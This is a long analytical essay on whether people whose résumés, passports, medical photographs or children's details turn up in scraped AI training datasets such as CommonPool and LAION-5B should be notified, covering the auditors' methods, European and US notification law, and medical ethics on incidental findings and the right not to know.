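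The search produced 3,770 hits, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. After the auditors removed everything illegible, obviously invented or not a résumé, 805 were left. For each one, they looked for a LinkedIn profile, a Facebook page or a news article about someone with the same name, and accepted a match only if at least three further details agreed, such as a middle name, job title, city, graduation year or university. They matched 168 résumés this way.

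Multiplying by a thousand gives about 168,000 such images in all of CommonPool. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000 and use the lower end as their headline figure. The interval accounts only for sampling error. The keyword search missed some résumés, and a search of captions found about 14,000 more possible ones in the sample, too many to check. The estimate also counts images, not people, and 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site.

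A match accurate enough for estimating how many people are affected may not be accurate enough for notifying one of them. Some of the three details identify a person better than others. A middle name and a graduation year narrow the field a great deal, but a job title, a big city and a large university could fit several people with a common name. Hong and colleagues give no error rate for their matches. A few wrong matches would barely change an estimate of 168,000, but each wrong letter could give a stranger somebody else's home address, date of birth or criminal record, which appear in some of the résumés.

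The 637 résumés without a match may describe invented people, or real people whose profiles are private or who have none. Writing only to matched people would also leave out those who had kept themselves off the internet, and they may mind the exposure most.

A résumé is often a better way to reach its owner than an online search. Most of the 168 résumés included contact details so that strangers could get in touch. Many are old, so an email address may no longer work or may now belong to somebody else, and a current online profile could then help to confirm the person's identity. The image's web address would usually help less, because 107 of the 168 images came from Bing and Pinterest image servers, which often hold copies of pictures posted elsewhere.

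### Was the matching an intrusion?

The auditors' search itself reduced the person's privacy to some extent. They took a document that its owner had perhaps forgotten, searched for that person by name and linked the document to what they found. Hong and colleagues themselves point out that scattered information gives people some protection because it is hard to put together, and that a scraper removes this protection by collecting the information in one place.

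Several things count in the auditors' favour. The names were already on the documents, and the profiles were public. The auditors stored the images on a secure server, published only totals, and put false details in their examples so that no reader could trace them. Their university's ethics board did not consider the online checks human-subjects research. Without the matching, the auditors could not have ruled out that many of the 805 résumés were convincing fakes, and a developer could have dismissed the finding for that reason.

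The intrusion on the 168 people was small, but it did not directly benefit them. The paper's ethics section, results, legal analysis and recommendations don't mention contacting them. Hong and colleagues discuss telling people mainly as a problem for a company that uses the whole dataset, because it would have to inform millions of people, most of whom it could not name. The auditors did not have that difficulty with the 168, whom they had already identified. They may have written to some of them privately, but the paper doesn't mention it or give a reason for not doing so.

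The same search would have been easier to defend if its purpose had been to warn these people, because looking up someone's profile to tell them that their passport number is in a public dataset serves their interest. It would also call for a stricter standard than three details, preferably one the recipient could confirm before seeing anything sensitive.

### Could face recognition be justified?

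A finder doesn't need face search for résumés, because the name is on the page, but may be tempted to use it for clinical photographs and covertly taken pictures, where a face may be the only lead. The same arithmetic that undermined Amazon's reports applies here. Suppose a face-search engine holds 100 million faces and wrongly matches one stranger in a million. A single search would then return about 100 strangers, and the right person might not be among the results. The finder would have to choose between lookalikes, and in these cases a message to the wrong person would do the most damage.

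Most of the faces that CommonPool's blurring tool missed covered fewer than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, and Hong and colleagues note that it may be hard to identify anyone from so small a face alone. The set also contains many sharper faces, but searching for any of them would give a private picture to the search engine's operator. The search would also rely on a collection of other people's faces that the operator had probably gathered without asking them. Regulators in several countries have ruled against Clearview AI for building such a collection from social media.

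A narrower use of face recognition is easier to defend. If a clinic or a host has already suggested who is in a picture, that person could agree to have it compared with a photograph they supply. The software would then check only whether the two faces match, without searching through strangers who might be mistaken for the right person. But somebody would still have to approach that person first, using a name from the clinic's files or the host's account records.

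## Does the law require that people be told?

Someone who finds a picture, confirms what it shows and identifies the person in it can usually keep quiet without breaking any law. Many laws require organizations to tell people about their data, but the obligation begins when an organization collects the data, when its security fails or when investigators open a criminal case, not when an auditor finds a picture. The auditor can still trigger someone else's obligation to notify by telling the right organization.

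### Europe's duty to inform

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, binds controllers, the people or organizations that decide why and how to use personal data. Under Article 14, a controller that obtains data from somewhere other than the person concerned must tell that person who it is, what kinds of data it holds, why it uses them, where they came from, and how to object or complain. It must do this within a month, or by the time it first passes the data on if that is sooner. A curator that publishes a table of captions and web addresses must therefore give notice by the day of release. A developer that downloads the pictures also becomes a controller and must give its own notice.

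Article 14 covers data taken from public pages. It requires the controller to state whether the data came from a publicly accessible source, which would make little sense if public data were exempt.

A caption with the full names and ages of two small boys, like the one Human Rights Watch found, is plainly personal data. An unlabelled face is personal data only if someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a method does not count if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). Face-search engines can now put a name to many clear photographs in seconds, so those photographs are probably personal data. But under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller need not gather extra information about people merely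 to comply with the regulation. A curator with an unlabelled clinical photograph may well hold personal data and still have no duty to find out whose it is.

### When individual notice takes too much effort

For scraped datasets, Article 14's exemption matters more than its rule. A controller can skip individual notice if it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, particularly in scientific research. It must then protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information. The GDPR's preamble lists the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards as factors to weigh. In an example from EU regulators, historians who obtain a 50-year-old dataset on 20,000 people, with no contact details, do not have to trace everyone in it.

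The leading case on the exemption predates the current image generators and concerns Bisnode, a business-information company that had copied records of millions of current and former sole traders from Poland's public registers. Bisnode emailed about 90,000 people and put a notice on its website for the rest. It argued that registered letters would cost more than 33 million złoty, more than its annual turnover. In March 2019 the Polish regulator rejected the argument, fined Bisnode about 943,000 złoty (€220,000) and ordered it to inform nearly six million more people. Bisnode had postal addresses or phone numbers for them, and the law did not require registered post. The regulator also noted that more than 12,000 of the 90,000 people emailed had objected to the use of their data.

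Bisnode challenged the decision, and in December 2019 a Warsaw administrative court agreed with the regulator that the company owed individual notice to people whose businesses were active or suspended. The court set aside the part of the decision about people who had closed their businesses, and sent the question of the fine back to the regulator. The Supreme Administrative Court appears to have left that result in place in 2023.

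Bisnode lost because it already had people's addresses. The same reasoning doesn't seem to apply to most of LAION-5B, because captions seldom include contact details. It is more likely to apply to résumés. Most of the 168 résumés that Hong and colleagues matched to real people gave contact details, and 112 included a physical address.

Regulators have nevertheless accepted that public notice can be enough for scraped training data. A task force of EU data protection authorities that examined ChatGPT wrote in May 2024 that Article 14 applies to web scraping, but that informing each person is usually impracticable, so the exemption could apply if the controller meets all its conditions. Guidance issued by the French regulator, the CNIL, in February 2025 accepts a general notice, such as a page on the developer's website, when the developer relies on third-party sources and cannot contact people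 individually. For a general-purpose model with very many sources, the CNIL generally considers it enough to name the categories of source or a few of the main sources.

In March 2023 Italy's regulator, the Garante, temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data. To resume, OpenAI had to publish information for both users and people who had never used ChatGPT, and to agree to a media campaign. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online to explain how the company collected training data and how people could object. A Rome court suspended the decision in 2025 and annulled it in March 2026, but the order is still the clearest example of a regulator trying to reach a whole population whose data a developer had scraped.

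The Dutch regulator was stricter with Clearview AI, which had collected more than 30 billion photographs to build its face-search engine. In September 2024 the regulator announced a €30.5 million fine, partly because Clearview had not adequately informed the people in its database. Clearview creates a biometric code for each face, which is more intrusive than a curator listing pictures. The company, which has no office in the EU, called the decision unlawful and unenforceable.

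These decisions all concern whole datasets, not a small group of people whom somebody had already identified. It is hard to argue that writing to the owners of 168 résumés takes disproportionate effort. But a curator does not know which of its billions of entries are résumés until an auditor points them out, and the Article 14 duty starts when the data is collected, not when someone discovers what it contains. No regulator appears to have decided whether the exemption lapses for people an audit has identified, though Bisnode suggests that it should.

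Newer laws on AI transparency also require only public notice. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the official template, large developers must list the top tenth of the web domains they scraped, ranked by volume. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to post a description of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. A person could learn from either disclosure that a site they once used was a source, but not that their own picture was copied.

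### When is it a breach?

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access to them. Article 33 requires the controller to report a breach to a regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the people affected when the risk to them is likely to be high. The controller can make a public announcement instead if individual messages would take disproportionate effort.

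A crawler that copies an open web page does not bypass any security, so the curator does not owe a breach notice for the copying. The copying may still be unlawful for other reasons, such as the lack of a proper legal basis.

The law is less clear on whether a website that let the crawler in must notify people. In 2021, phone numbers and other details of about 533 million Facebook users appeared online after scrapers had abused a feature for finding contacts. Facebook said it did not plan to notify them. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company was not sure whom to tell, that users could not fix the problem, and that the data were public. Ireland's regulator later fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €265 million for how it had designed the feature, not for failing to send breach notices. In August 2023, however, twelve privacy regulators from around the world jointly warned websites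 that mass scraping can be a reportable breach in many countries. Their view fits a site that tried and failed to limit access better than it fits a family blog open to every visitor and crawler.

The legal position changes if the data had already leaked before it was scraped. If someone stole Lapine's photographs from her doctor's files, as she believes, the theft was a breach at the practice, and the scraping only spread the photographs further. A hospital or school in the EU whose files turn up in a training set could have to notify every patient or pupil affected, even if the leak happened years ago. Under the EU regulators' guidance, a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. In one of the guidance's examples, a third party sends a controller evidence that the controller disclosed data by mistake.

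An auditor who writes to a hospital with good evidence that a picture came from its records can start the hospital's 72-hour deadline. The hospital also has the patient's name and address, which the auditor lacks. This works only if the auditor recognises the source and the source still exists. In Lapine's case, the doctor had died four years before she found the pictures.

Identity documents seldom show whether they were leaked. Hong and colleagues traced one, a military document with a US social security number, to a social media account in the owner's name, so the owner had probably posted it. The copy in the dataset came from another image site.

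### Europe's proposed changes

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. It would change the test for reporting a breach to regulators but not the test for telling individuals. McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* explains that controllers would have to report a breach only if it is likely to cause a high risk, the threshold that already applies to telling individuals, and would have 96 hours to do so. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor support this change. According to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, it would cut paperwork without weakening anyone's protection. That is probably right in most cases, but regulators can order a controller to tell people about a breach, and they can't do that if they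 don't know about it.

The Omnibus also contains new exemptions from the duty to inform. One applies when people can be expected to have the information already. It would not cover controllers that pass the data on, or processing likely to put people at high risk (Taylor Wessing, 2025). This exemption concerns data that a controller collects directly from people, so it would leave Article 14 unchanged. A second exemption, for scientific research, largely copies the one already in Article 14.

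The proposed change most relevant to audits is a new exception to Article 9 of the GDPR, which generally bans the use of data about health, religion, ethnic origin or sex life, among other things. The Commission wants the exception to cover developers who pick up such data unintentionally while scraping the web. Under the proposed text, reproduced by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they still found in a dataset or model. If removal took disproportionate effort, for example because it meant rebuilding the model, they would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties, according to the Commission's explanation quoted by Pinsent Masons.

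The member states' draft of June 2026 is stricter. It would require a developer to erase the data unless that is technically impossible or would take "manifestly disproportionate effort". The developer would also have to document its assessment.

The texts quoted here contain no duty to tell the person. Hong and colleagues found 22 captions in their CommonPool sample that gave someone's full name and sexual orientation, including one about a high school student at a queer event. The student had given an interview and a photograph to a news site. Under the new rule, a developer that came across this caption would delete it without having to tell the student. Deletion would help the student, who might still want to know that other copies of the dataset exist. Unless the developer had kept the web address, nobody could then reach the student through the news site. The rule would not cover passports,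 home addresses or ordinary photographs of children, because none of these is sensitive data under Article 9.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026) reports that the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and allows some use of sensitive data in AI training with safeguards. It also replaces the Commission's single EU portal for reporting incidents with national ones. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027. The Council and Parliament can negotiate a final text only after that, and until they do, the existing GDPR applies.

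The position would also let companies train on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest, subject to a right to object. *AI* (2026), a statement from noyb, the Austrian privacy group led by Max Schrems, calls this a "digital expropriation" and argues that the safeguards add nothing to rights people already have. noyb overstates the change somewhat, since the EDPB had already accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI training in some cases. But a right to object, like CommonPool's opt-out service, only helps people who already know their data is there. The EDPB saw this problem and, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, asked that people receive more information than the GDPR normally requires and be told early about the right to object.

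### Collection notices elsewhere

Australia has a duty similar to Article 14. Katharine Kemp, a law professor, explains in CHOICE's *Photos of Australian kids found in huge AI training data set* that public photographs can be personal information there, as the country's privacy regulator found when it ruled against Clearview in 2021. An organization that collects such photographs must give the people concerned a collection notice, but Kemp considers it vanishingly unlikely that a company scraping the web would notify everybody. The law requires reasonable steps, so a scraper would probably argue, as in Europe, that notifying everyone would take too much effort.

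India's data protection act of 2023 excludes data that people have made public themselves. The exclusion matters because India and the United States were the most common countries on the résumés in CommonPool, and many people had posted those résumés to find work.

The United States has no general federal law requiring companies to inform people whose data they obtained elsewhere. State privacy laws such as California's mostly require companies to post a privacy policy on their website, and they exclude much information that people or the media have lawfully made public. Hong and colleagues argue that lawmakers should narrow what counts as "publicly available" information, because someone who posts a résumé for employers has not agreed to its use for training.

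COPPA, a federal children's privacy law, requires online services that collect information from children under 13 to notify parents and get their consent. But a scraper usually collects information about children from pages that adults wrote. Hong and colleagues looked at 315 entries from sites in COPPA certification programmes and found 14 children's faces and 14 names. They could not tell who had supplied the information, and they argue that no scraper could either.

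### American breach and health laws

Every US state has a breach notification law. California's is typical in requiring a business to notify residents when an unauthorized person acquires computerized personal information it holds about them. The law covers a name combined with data such as a social security, passport or driving licence number, a payment card number with its security code, or medical information. Since January 2026, businesses have had 30 days to send the notice. A business can use email, its website and the state's major media instead of letters if notification would cost more than $250,000, more than 500,000 people are affected, or it lacks contact details.

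A passport scan in CommonPool contains the kind of information these laws protect, but the curator owes no notice because nobody broke into its systems. The laws also exclude some public information. California excludes only information that government records lawfully make available to the public, while some other states also exclude information from newspapers or other widely distributed media. A stolen passport scan on an image-hosting site fits neither exclusion. If the scan came from a hotel's hacked booking system, the hotel would owe the notice even though the scan is now publicly available.

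The federal health privacy rule, HIPAA, has a stronger duty to report breaches, but it covers only health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, firms that process claims, and their contractors. Dataset curators, developers and auditors normally fall outside it. A covered clinic must treat any improper disclosure of patient information as a breach unless it can show a low probability that the data was compromised. It must write to each patient, or to the next of kin if the patient has died, within 60 days of discovering the breach. It must also tell the federal health department and, if the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state, the media.

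HIPAA treats a full-face photograph as identifying even without a name, so a picture like Lapine's qualifies. The 60 days start when the clinic learns of the breach or would have learned of it with reasonable diligence, so an auditor's message can start the clock, as it can in Europe. The other patients photographed in LAION-5B could be notified this way without a face search if a watermark, caption or web address pointed to the clinic.

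### Reports of CSAM and the rights of victims

Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they actually know of it. They do not have to search for it. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. The duty covers companies that offer communication or storage services to the public, including many large AI developers, but it is less clear how it applies to material that such a company scraped for training and no user ever uploaded. It does not normally cover a university laboratory or a charity that assembles a list of links. Some states also require computer technicians or photo processors to report CSAM they come across at work.

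NCMEC passes reports to the police. Section 2258A does not require the provider to tell the child, and a provider would rarely know who the child is.

For intimate images of adults, the law relies on the person shown to act first. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from that person, who cannot make the request without knowing about the image.

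Victims of federal crimes have a right to notice. The Victims' Rights and Restitution Act requires officials to identify victims and inform them of their rights "at the earliest opportunity after the detection of a crime", unless this would interfere with an investigation. The Crime Victims' Rights Act adds the rights to be notified of court proceedings, to be heard and to receive restitution. *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Notify Victims* (2021), by the Justice Department's inspector general, sets out these rights and notes that, under official guidelines, a child shown in CSAM is presumed to have been harmed by anyone who possessed or distributed it. A survivor can therefore count as a victim in a case against a stranger who only downloaded the picture.

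The duty to notify falls on government officials, and the inspector general describes the first notice as something the FBI sends after it opens a case, although "the detection of a crime" could literally describe a hash match in a training set. Few such matches are likely to lead to a case, because the host may be abroad, the link may be dead, and the curator may never have known what it listed. Neither Stanford nor LAION has mentioned a prosecution resulting from the audit of LAION-5B. Without a case, a survivor whose image was in the set has no right under these two acts to be told.

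### What binds an auditor

In the EU, an auditor who downloads a dataset to examine it is also a controller. A university team must give the people in its sample the same Article 14 notice as the curator, and can rely on the same research exemption. The case for that exemption is strong for an unexamined random sample but much weaker for anyone the team has identified by name. National exemptions for journalism and academic expression, which vary by country, may also exempt reporters and some campaigners from giving notice.

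An auditor in the United States has far fewer obligations. Breach laws would apply if someone stole the auditor's own copy, and university ethics rules may apply to the research, but neither requires the auditor to notify someone whose passport is in the dataset. Hong and colleagues worked mostly at American universities, so no federal or state law obviously required them to contact the 168 people they identified.

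The law can also make notifying people risky. In the EU, the auditor needs a legal basis to look someone up and write to them, though protecting that person from fraud should normally qualify as a legitimate interest. If a letter reaches the wrong person and reveals a stranger's medical history, that is itself a personal data breach, and the auditor may have to report it and tell the person whose history it was. A cautious university lawyer could easily conclude that not notifying anyone is safer for the auditor, and it usually is.

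### Who must tell whom

| Who owes the notice | What starts the duty | Who must hear | Does a find in a scraped set count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curator or developer (GDPR, Article 14) | Obtaining someone's data from elsewhere | That person, or the public if individual notice takes disproportionate effort | The duty began at collection; regulators generally accept public notice |
| Any controller (GDPR, Articles 33 and 34) | A security breach | The regulator; the people affected if the risk is high | Only if the data leaked from that controller |
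| US business (state breach laws) | Unauthorized acquisition of data it holds | Affected residents and often a state official | Only if the data leaked from that business |
| US clinic or insurer (HIPAA) | Improper disclosure of patient information | The patient and the health department, sometimes the media | Yes, if the picture came from its files |
| US online service provider (section 2258A) | Actual knowledge of apparent CSAM | NCMEC | Yes, if the provider is covered; the child need not be told |
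| US federal investigators | In practice, opening a case | The victim or a guardian | Only if the find leads to a case |
| Host in the EU (Digital Services Act) | Removing a picture as illegal or against its rules | The uploader | Yes, but the person pictured need not be told |
| Auditor | Obtaining the data, in the EU; usually nothing, in the United States | As for a curator, in the EU | No separate duty to report a find to the person |

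None of these laws clearly required anyone to notify the families of the two boys in the Australian caption. As far as anyone knows, their preschool was not hacked. The police had no reason to open a case, and a general notice on LAION's website would probably satisfy a European regulator. Human Rights Watch also had no clear legal duty to contact the boys' parents.

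## Do people have a right to know, and a right not to know?

Someone who finds sensitive data in a training set may have a moral duty to tell the people it concerns, even without a legal duty to do so. Most of the thinking on this comes from medicine, where doctors, researchers and philosophers have argued for decades over what to tell people about their own bodies.

### Reasons for telling

The most practical reason to notify people is that they may be able to do something useful. Hong and colleagues found pictures of credit cards showing the holder's full name and the security code. A curator can delete the dataset's link to such a picture, but only the cardholder or the bank can cancel the card. This reason is weaker when someone else can do everything necessary. If a school takes down a photograph that exists nowhere else, telling the parents gives them little extra protection.

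People may also have a claim to the truth about themselves, whether or not they can use it. In *The Right to Know*, the bioethicists Schaefer and Savulescu (2018) argue that anyone who accepts a right to refuse information about oneself should accept a right to receive it, because both rest on control over one's own life. They cite a survey of 105 volunteers in brain-imaging studies, 97% of whom wanted to be told about incurable cancers and 91% about harmless abnormalities. Those volunteers had agreed to take part in research and were asked about medical findings, so the figures are weak evidence of how many people would want to know that their photographs or other data were in a training set.

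The student whose name and sexual orientation appear in a CommonPool caption is a clearer test. Suppose the student now works somewhere hostile to gay people and believes that one old news article is the only public record of their orientation. Nobody can take back the copies of the dataset, but if the student knew about them, they might confide in different people or take different jobs. Without that knowledge, the student bases these choices on a false belief.

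Respect for the person is a related reason to notify them. A finder who decides that someone is better off not knowing makes a decision about that person's life without asking. Schaefer and Savulescu also argue from reciprocity that because participants give researchers knowledge, researchers should give them knowledge in return. People in scraped datasets never volunteered, which if anything increases what the curators and developers owe them. Auditors owe something too, at least to people such as the 168 whose résumés the CommonPool team used as evidence.

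The last reason is accountability, since nobody can be held responsible for a harm that hasn't been discovered. But it is enough for somebody to know about the harm, such as the Brazilian regulator that acted against Meta. Accountability is therefore a good argument for publishing audits but a weaker one for writing to each person, unless the person has a claim, such as for compensation, that nobody else can bring.

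### Reasons for staying silent

Notifying someone can cause distress and bring no benefit. Suppose someone filmed a woman with a hidden camera years ago and she never found out. If the host has deleted the picture and the remaining copies are on unknown machines, a letter would tell her that she had been violated and leave her with nothing to do about it. *Incidental findings of uncertain significance*, a paper on ambiguous medical results, similarly argues that a person may reasonably prefer ignorance to psychological harm.

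How often such news does lasting damage is an empirical question, and the example is also less clear than it looks. The man who filmed her may be a landlord or former partner she still sees every week, in which case the letter could protect her. A finder seldom knows enough about her life to tell whether this is so, but she does. Silence can also mislead people. Schaefer and Savulescu cite interviews in which people who had taken genetic tests assumed that hearing nothing meant good news. Someone who reads about an audit and receives no letter could make the same mistake.

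Notifying people can also intrude on their privacy, because the finder first has to identify them. *A Systematic Review of the Management of Incidental Findings in Genomic Research* notes that some scholars object to re-identifying research participants just to offer them findings. Genetics researchers often remove names to protect participants, and looking someone up undoes that protection. People in a scraped dataset never had it, and their names may be printed on the picture. The objection is therefore strong for an unlabelled ultrasound but weak for a résumé, which usually names its subject.

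An ultrasound on a baby shower invitation falls between the two. The invitation may include a phone number, so the finder could call without searching for anyone. But a relative may answer, or the pregnancy may have ended in a loss. An old party invitation probably poses little risk to the parents, so the finder would do better to get the link deleted without contacting the family, unless the picture also shows something like a current home address.

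The chance of error weakens the case for telling people, because their claim to the truth cannot justify a message that is probably false or too uncertain to tell them anything definite. *Incidental findings of uncertain significance* makes a similar distinction between information and knowledge. If a finder only suspects that a face in the data is someone's, telling that person may leave them worrying for years without being able to settle the question.

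### The right not to know

The idea of a right not to know comes mainly from genetics. A child of someone with Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disease, has a 50% chance of developing it. A test can show whether they will, but some people prefer not to take it. The Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine protects that wish.

In 2004, the legal scholar Roberto Andorno published a well-known defence of the right not to know. He argued that people can autonomously choose not to know something, and that forcing the information on them takes that choice away. In his view, people must claim the right by an explicit choice, and it gives way when silence would put others at risk of serious harm.

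Few people in a training set have made that choice, so Andorno's version gives most of them little protection. Laurie, a legal scholar at Edinburgh, replied that privacy was a better basis than autonomy. In his view, people have a psychological privacy that unwarranted disclosures can invade. This protects people who have never expressed a wish either way, but it leaves the finder to judge whether a disclosure is warranted.

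Other critics reject the right not to know altogether. Some object that autonomy cannot justify ignorance, because people need relevant facts to govern their own lives. Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *The Right Not to Know*, reply with the example of Elizabeth, who lived in the nineteenth century and could not have known whether she carried the Huntington's gene. If lacking that fact destroyed a person's autonomy, nobody before genetic testing would have been autonomous. It makes more sense to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, so that a person can decline some facts and still run their own life.

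Harris (2020), in *Is there a right not to know?*, objects on different grounds, arguing that such a right would conflict with everyone else's freedom of speech. This is a reason not to punish a finder who writes to someone, but it neither obliges the finder to write nor helps a finder who worries that a letter would be cruel. Dive (2021), in *From a Right to a Preference*, treats the wish not to know as one consideration among several. That suits training sets better than an absolute right would, because the finder usually has to guess whether the person wants to know.

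Davies and Savulescu offer a way to guess whether someone would want to be told. They discuss John Stuart Mill's example of a traveller about to cross an unsafe bridge. A bystander may stop him to give a warning, because it is safe to assume that he wants to avoid falling more than he wants to be left alone. Someone whose passport is exposed to thieves is in much the same position. Nearly everyone would accept an unpleasant email to avoid fraud, and delay makes the fraud more likely. A finder cannot safely assume what the woman filmed by a hidden camera would want, because some people in her position would want to know no matter what and others would not. Her case may also be less urgent, which leaves time to take advice before approaching her.

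Asking a person whether she wants to be told gives away much of the answer. As Davies and Savulescu put it, "the asking does the telling". A message that asks whether she would like to hear about a private image of herself tells her that one exists. They point out that doctors avoid this problem in pregnancy by offering everyone the same screening, so the offer reveals nothing about any one patient. A clearinghouse could similarly ask every survivor it is in touch with, before any particular find, whether they want to hear of future ones. For genetics, Laurie suggested a register where people could record in advance that they don't want to be told. Both methods require an existing list of people, and nobody has such a list for the owners of résumés or the victims of hidden cameras.

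The right not to know is limited in whom it binds and what it covers. Davies and Savulescu describe it as a right against particular professionals, such as a patient's own doctor, and not against everyone. An auditor is a stranger, so a data subject may have no such right against the auditor, only an ordinary claim to considerate treatment. Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, adds that a patient can have a duty to find out, for the sake of others, and still have a right that doctors not force the news on them. Someone whose résumé is in the dataset has weaker grounds for refusing to hear about it if the résumé also exposes their children. Parents of a child pictured in a training set have even weaker grounds, because the safety at stake is their child's.

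### Why ethics boards seldom ask

An ethics board could raise these questions before anyone builds or audits a dataset. U.S. boards seldom do so for scraped data because of how federal rules define research on people. The Common Rule, the main federal regulation, defines a human subject as a living person with whom the researcher interacts, or about whom the researcher obtains or uses identifiable private information.

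A team that scrapes the web doesn't interact with anyone. Private information means information from settings where people can reasonably expect that nobody is recording them, or information they gave for a specific purpose and reasonably expect to stay out of public view. A board can reason that a picture on an open web page is not private by this definition. On that reasoning, the project has no human subjects and falls outside the rule. Even if a board considers the information private, the rule exempts secondary research on it when it is publicly available. Hong and colleagues' board found that their project had no human subjects, although the team had looked up 168 people by name.

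This reasoning makes some sense, because boards exist mainly to protect people from what researchers do to them, and a historian should not need permission to read old newspapers. But it fits some pictures much better than others. The Common Rule gives a medical record as its example of private information, and Lapine's photograph was part of one, so it meets the definition. A board that classifies a whole dataset as public never considers individual photographs like hers.

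Critics also reject the idea that information is either public or private. Lohanimit and colleagues rely on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that each setting has its own norms about where information may go. Parents who post an ultrasound expect friends and relatives to see it, and a company that trains a model on it breaks that expectation even if the page was open to everyone. Scheuerman and colleagues review research that supports this view of what people expect, finding that people's feelings about researchers using their online data depend on the type of data, the purpose and who collects it.

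The Common Rule also tells boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results among its risks, yet much of the harm from a dataset comes later, when strangers download it. *Autobiography of an Audit* (Keyes, Austin and Zimmer, 2020) argues that limited board oversight and researchers' guardedness about their own data greatly reduce scrutiny of datasets built from online content. Hong and colleagues want boards to re-examine their exemptions and the web-scraped datasets they have already approved.

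The classification affects notice. When a board reviews a study and waives consent because asking everyone would be impracticable, one condition is that the researchers give people relevant information afterwards, where appropriate. That condition doesn't apply to projects classified as not involving human subjects. Review would have required someone to decide whether to tell the people in these datasets, though it would not have guaranteed that anyone told them.

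### The rules for incidental findings

Medical researchers have rules for a similar problem. A scan for a memory study may show a tumour, and a genetic study may show that a man is not his child's father. *Incidental Findings in Study Participants* quotes the usual definition of an incidental finding, which comes from Susan Wolf and colleagues in 2008. Such a finding concerns a participant, has "potential health or reproductive importance", and turns up during research but lies beyond its aims.

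According to Schaefer and Savulescu, most commentators require that a finding be valid, matter to the person's health, and be something doctors can act on. Wolf and colleagues sorted findings by their likely net benefit. In their view, researchers should offer findings of strong benefit, may offer those of possible benefit, and should withhold those unlikely to help. Researchers should also plan for such findings in advance and ask participants during consent whether they want to hear of them.

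Suppose a training set contains a patient's photograph with a clinic's watermark in the corner. A researcher following the medical rules would first check that the finding is valid by establishing that the picture shows a real patient and identifying that patient. The clinic can do this from its files without telling the researcher the patient's name.

The next test is whether the finding is serious. Read literally, the medical rules would exclude both the photograph and a stolen passport, because having them online does not make anyone ill. The test is useful only if it also covers fraud, threats to safety and the exposure of private facts. A picture of a face with a visible disease and a name in the caption would then be serious, but a picture of an unrecognisable hand would not.

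Then the researcher would ask whether anyone can act on the finding. In medicine the patient has to know, because doctors can't treat a tumour without the patient's agreement. The host and the curator can delete their copies of a photograph without involving the patient, but other steps may require the patient, such as complaining to a regulator, suing the clinic or warning relatives who are also recognisable. No one can recall copies that strangers have already downloaded, and it may be impossible to undo the training of a model. The finding is therefore only partly actionable, and the case for telling the patient depends on what the patient can do that others cannot.

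Finally, the researcher would check what the person had agreed to be told, but there is no such agreement in Lapine's case. Nobody could have asked her in 2013 whether she wanted news about datasets, because LAION-5B did not exist until nine years later.

The medical rules also assume that the finder and the person know each other. Even within medicine, the review of genomic research reports that some scholars think researchers owe participants less than doctors owe patients. An auditor and a data subject have never met, which weakens the duty and makes a message about medical photographs harder to believe.

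Genetics guidelines offer a different method. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised telling people who have their genome sequenced about defects in any of 56 genes linked to 24 serious diseases. New Scientist's *The Right to Genetic Ignorance* (2013) called the resulting dispute "an ethical row". Much of it was about the college's advice to report these results whatever the patient preferred. The college allowed patients to opt out in 2014. The list, which is voluntary and meant for clinicians, had grown to 78 genes by 2022.

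Auditors could borrow the idea of a list, agreeing in advance that they would always try to notify people directly about certain finds, such as passports, payment cards with their security codes, and children's names alongside a location. Each team would then not have to decide the question again as a publication deadline approached. The list would still leave out the hard cases, where the consequences depend on the person's circumstances.

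In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies recommended deciding case by case whether to return research results to participants. The case for returning a result is stronger when the result is more valuable to the participant and easier to return. The committee counted personal as well as medical value. This is the easiest of the medical rules to apply to training sets. If a résumé contains a passport number and a working email address, notifying its owner would be both valuable and easy. Learning about a hidden-camera picture may be of great value to the person in it, but hardly anyone would be able to tell them.

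Schaefer and Savulescu would go further and report anything that participants can be expected to understand, whether or not it helps them. Most people can understand that their photograph is in a list used to train AI, but it is much harder to explain what it means for a trained model to have stored it. Schaefer and Savulescu's standard also applies only to people taking part in research, which excludes people in a scraped dataset.

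### Does the duty fall on the finder?

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, comes closer to the auditor's situation. It sets out ethical principles for research on computers and networks, where a study can harm people the researchers never meet. It takes respect for persons, beneficence and justice from the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of American research ethics, and adds respect for law and the public interest. It also directs researchers to consider everyone their work might harm, including people who are not formally research subjects, and to plan how to limit any harm that occurs. Such a plan can include telling those affected. The report has no legal force, and it mostly concerns harm that the research itself causes, whereas an auditor usually finds harm that someone else caused.

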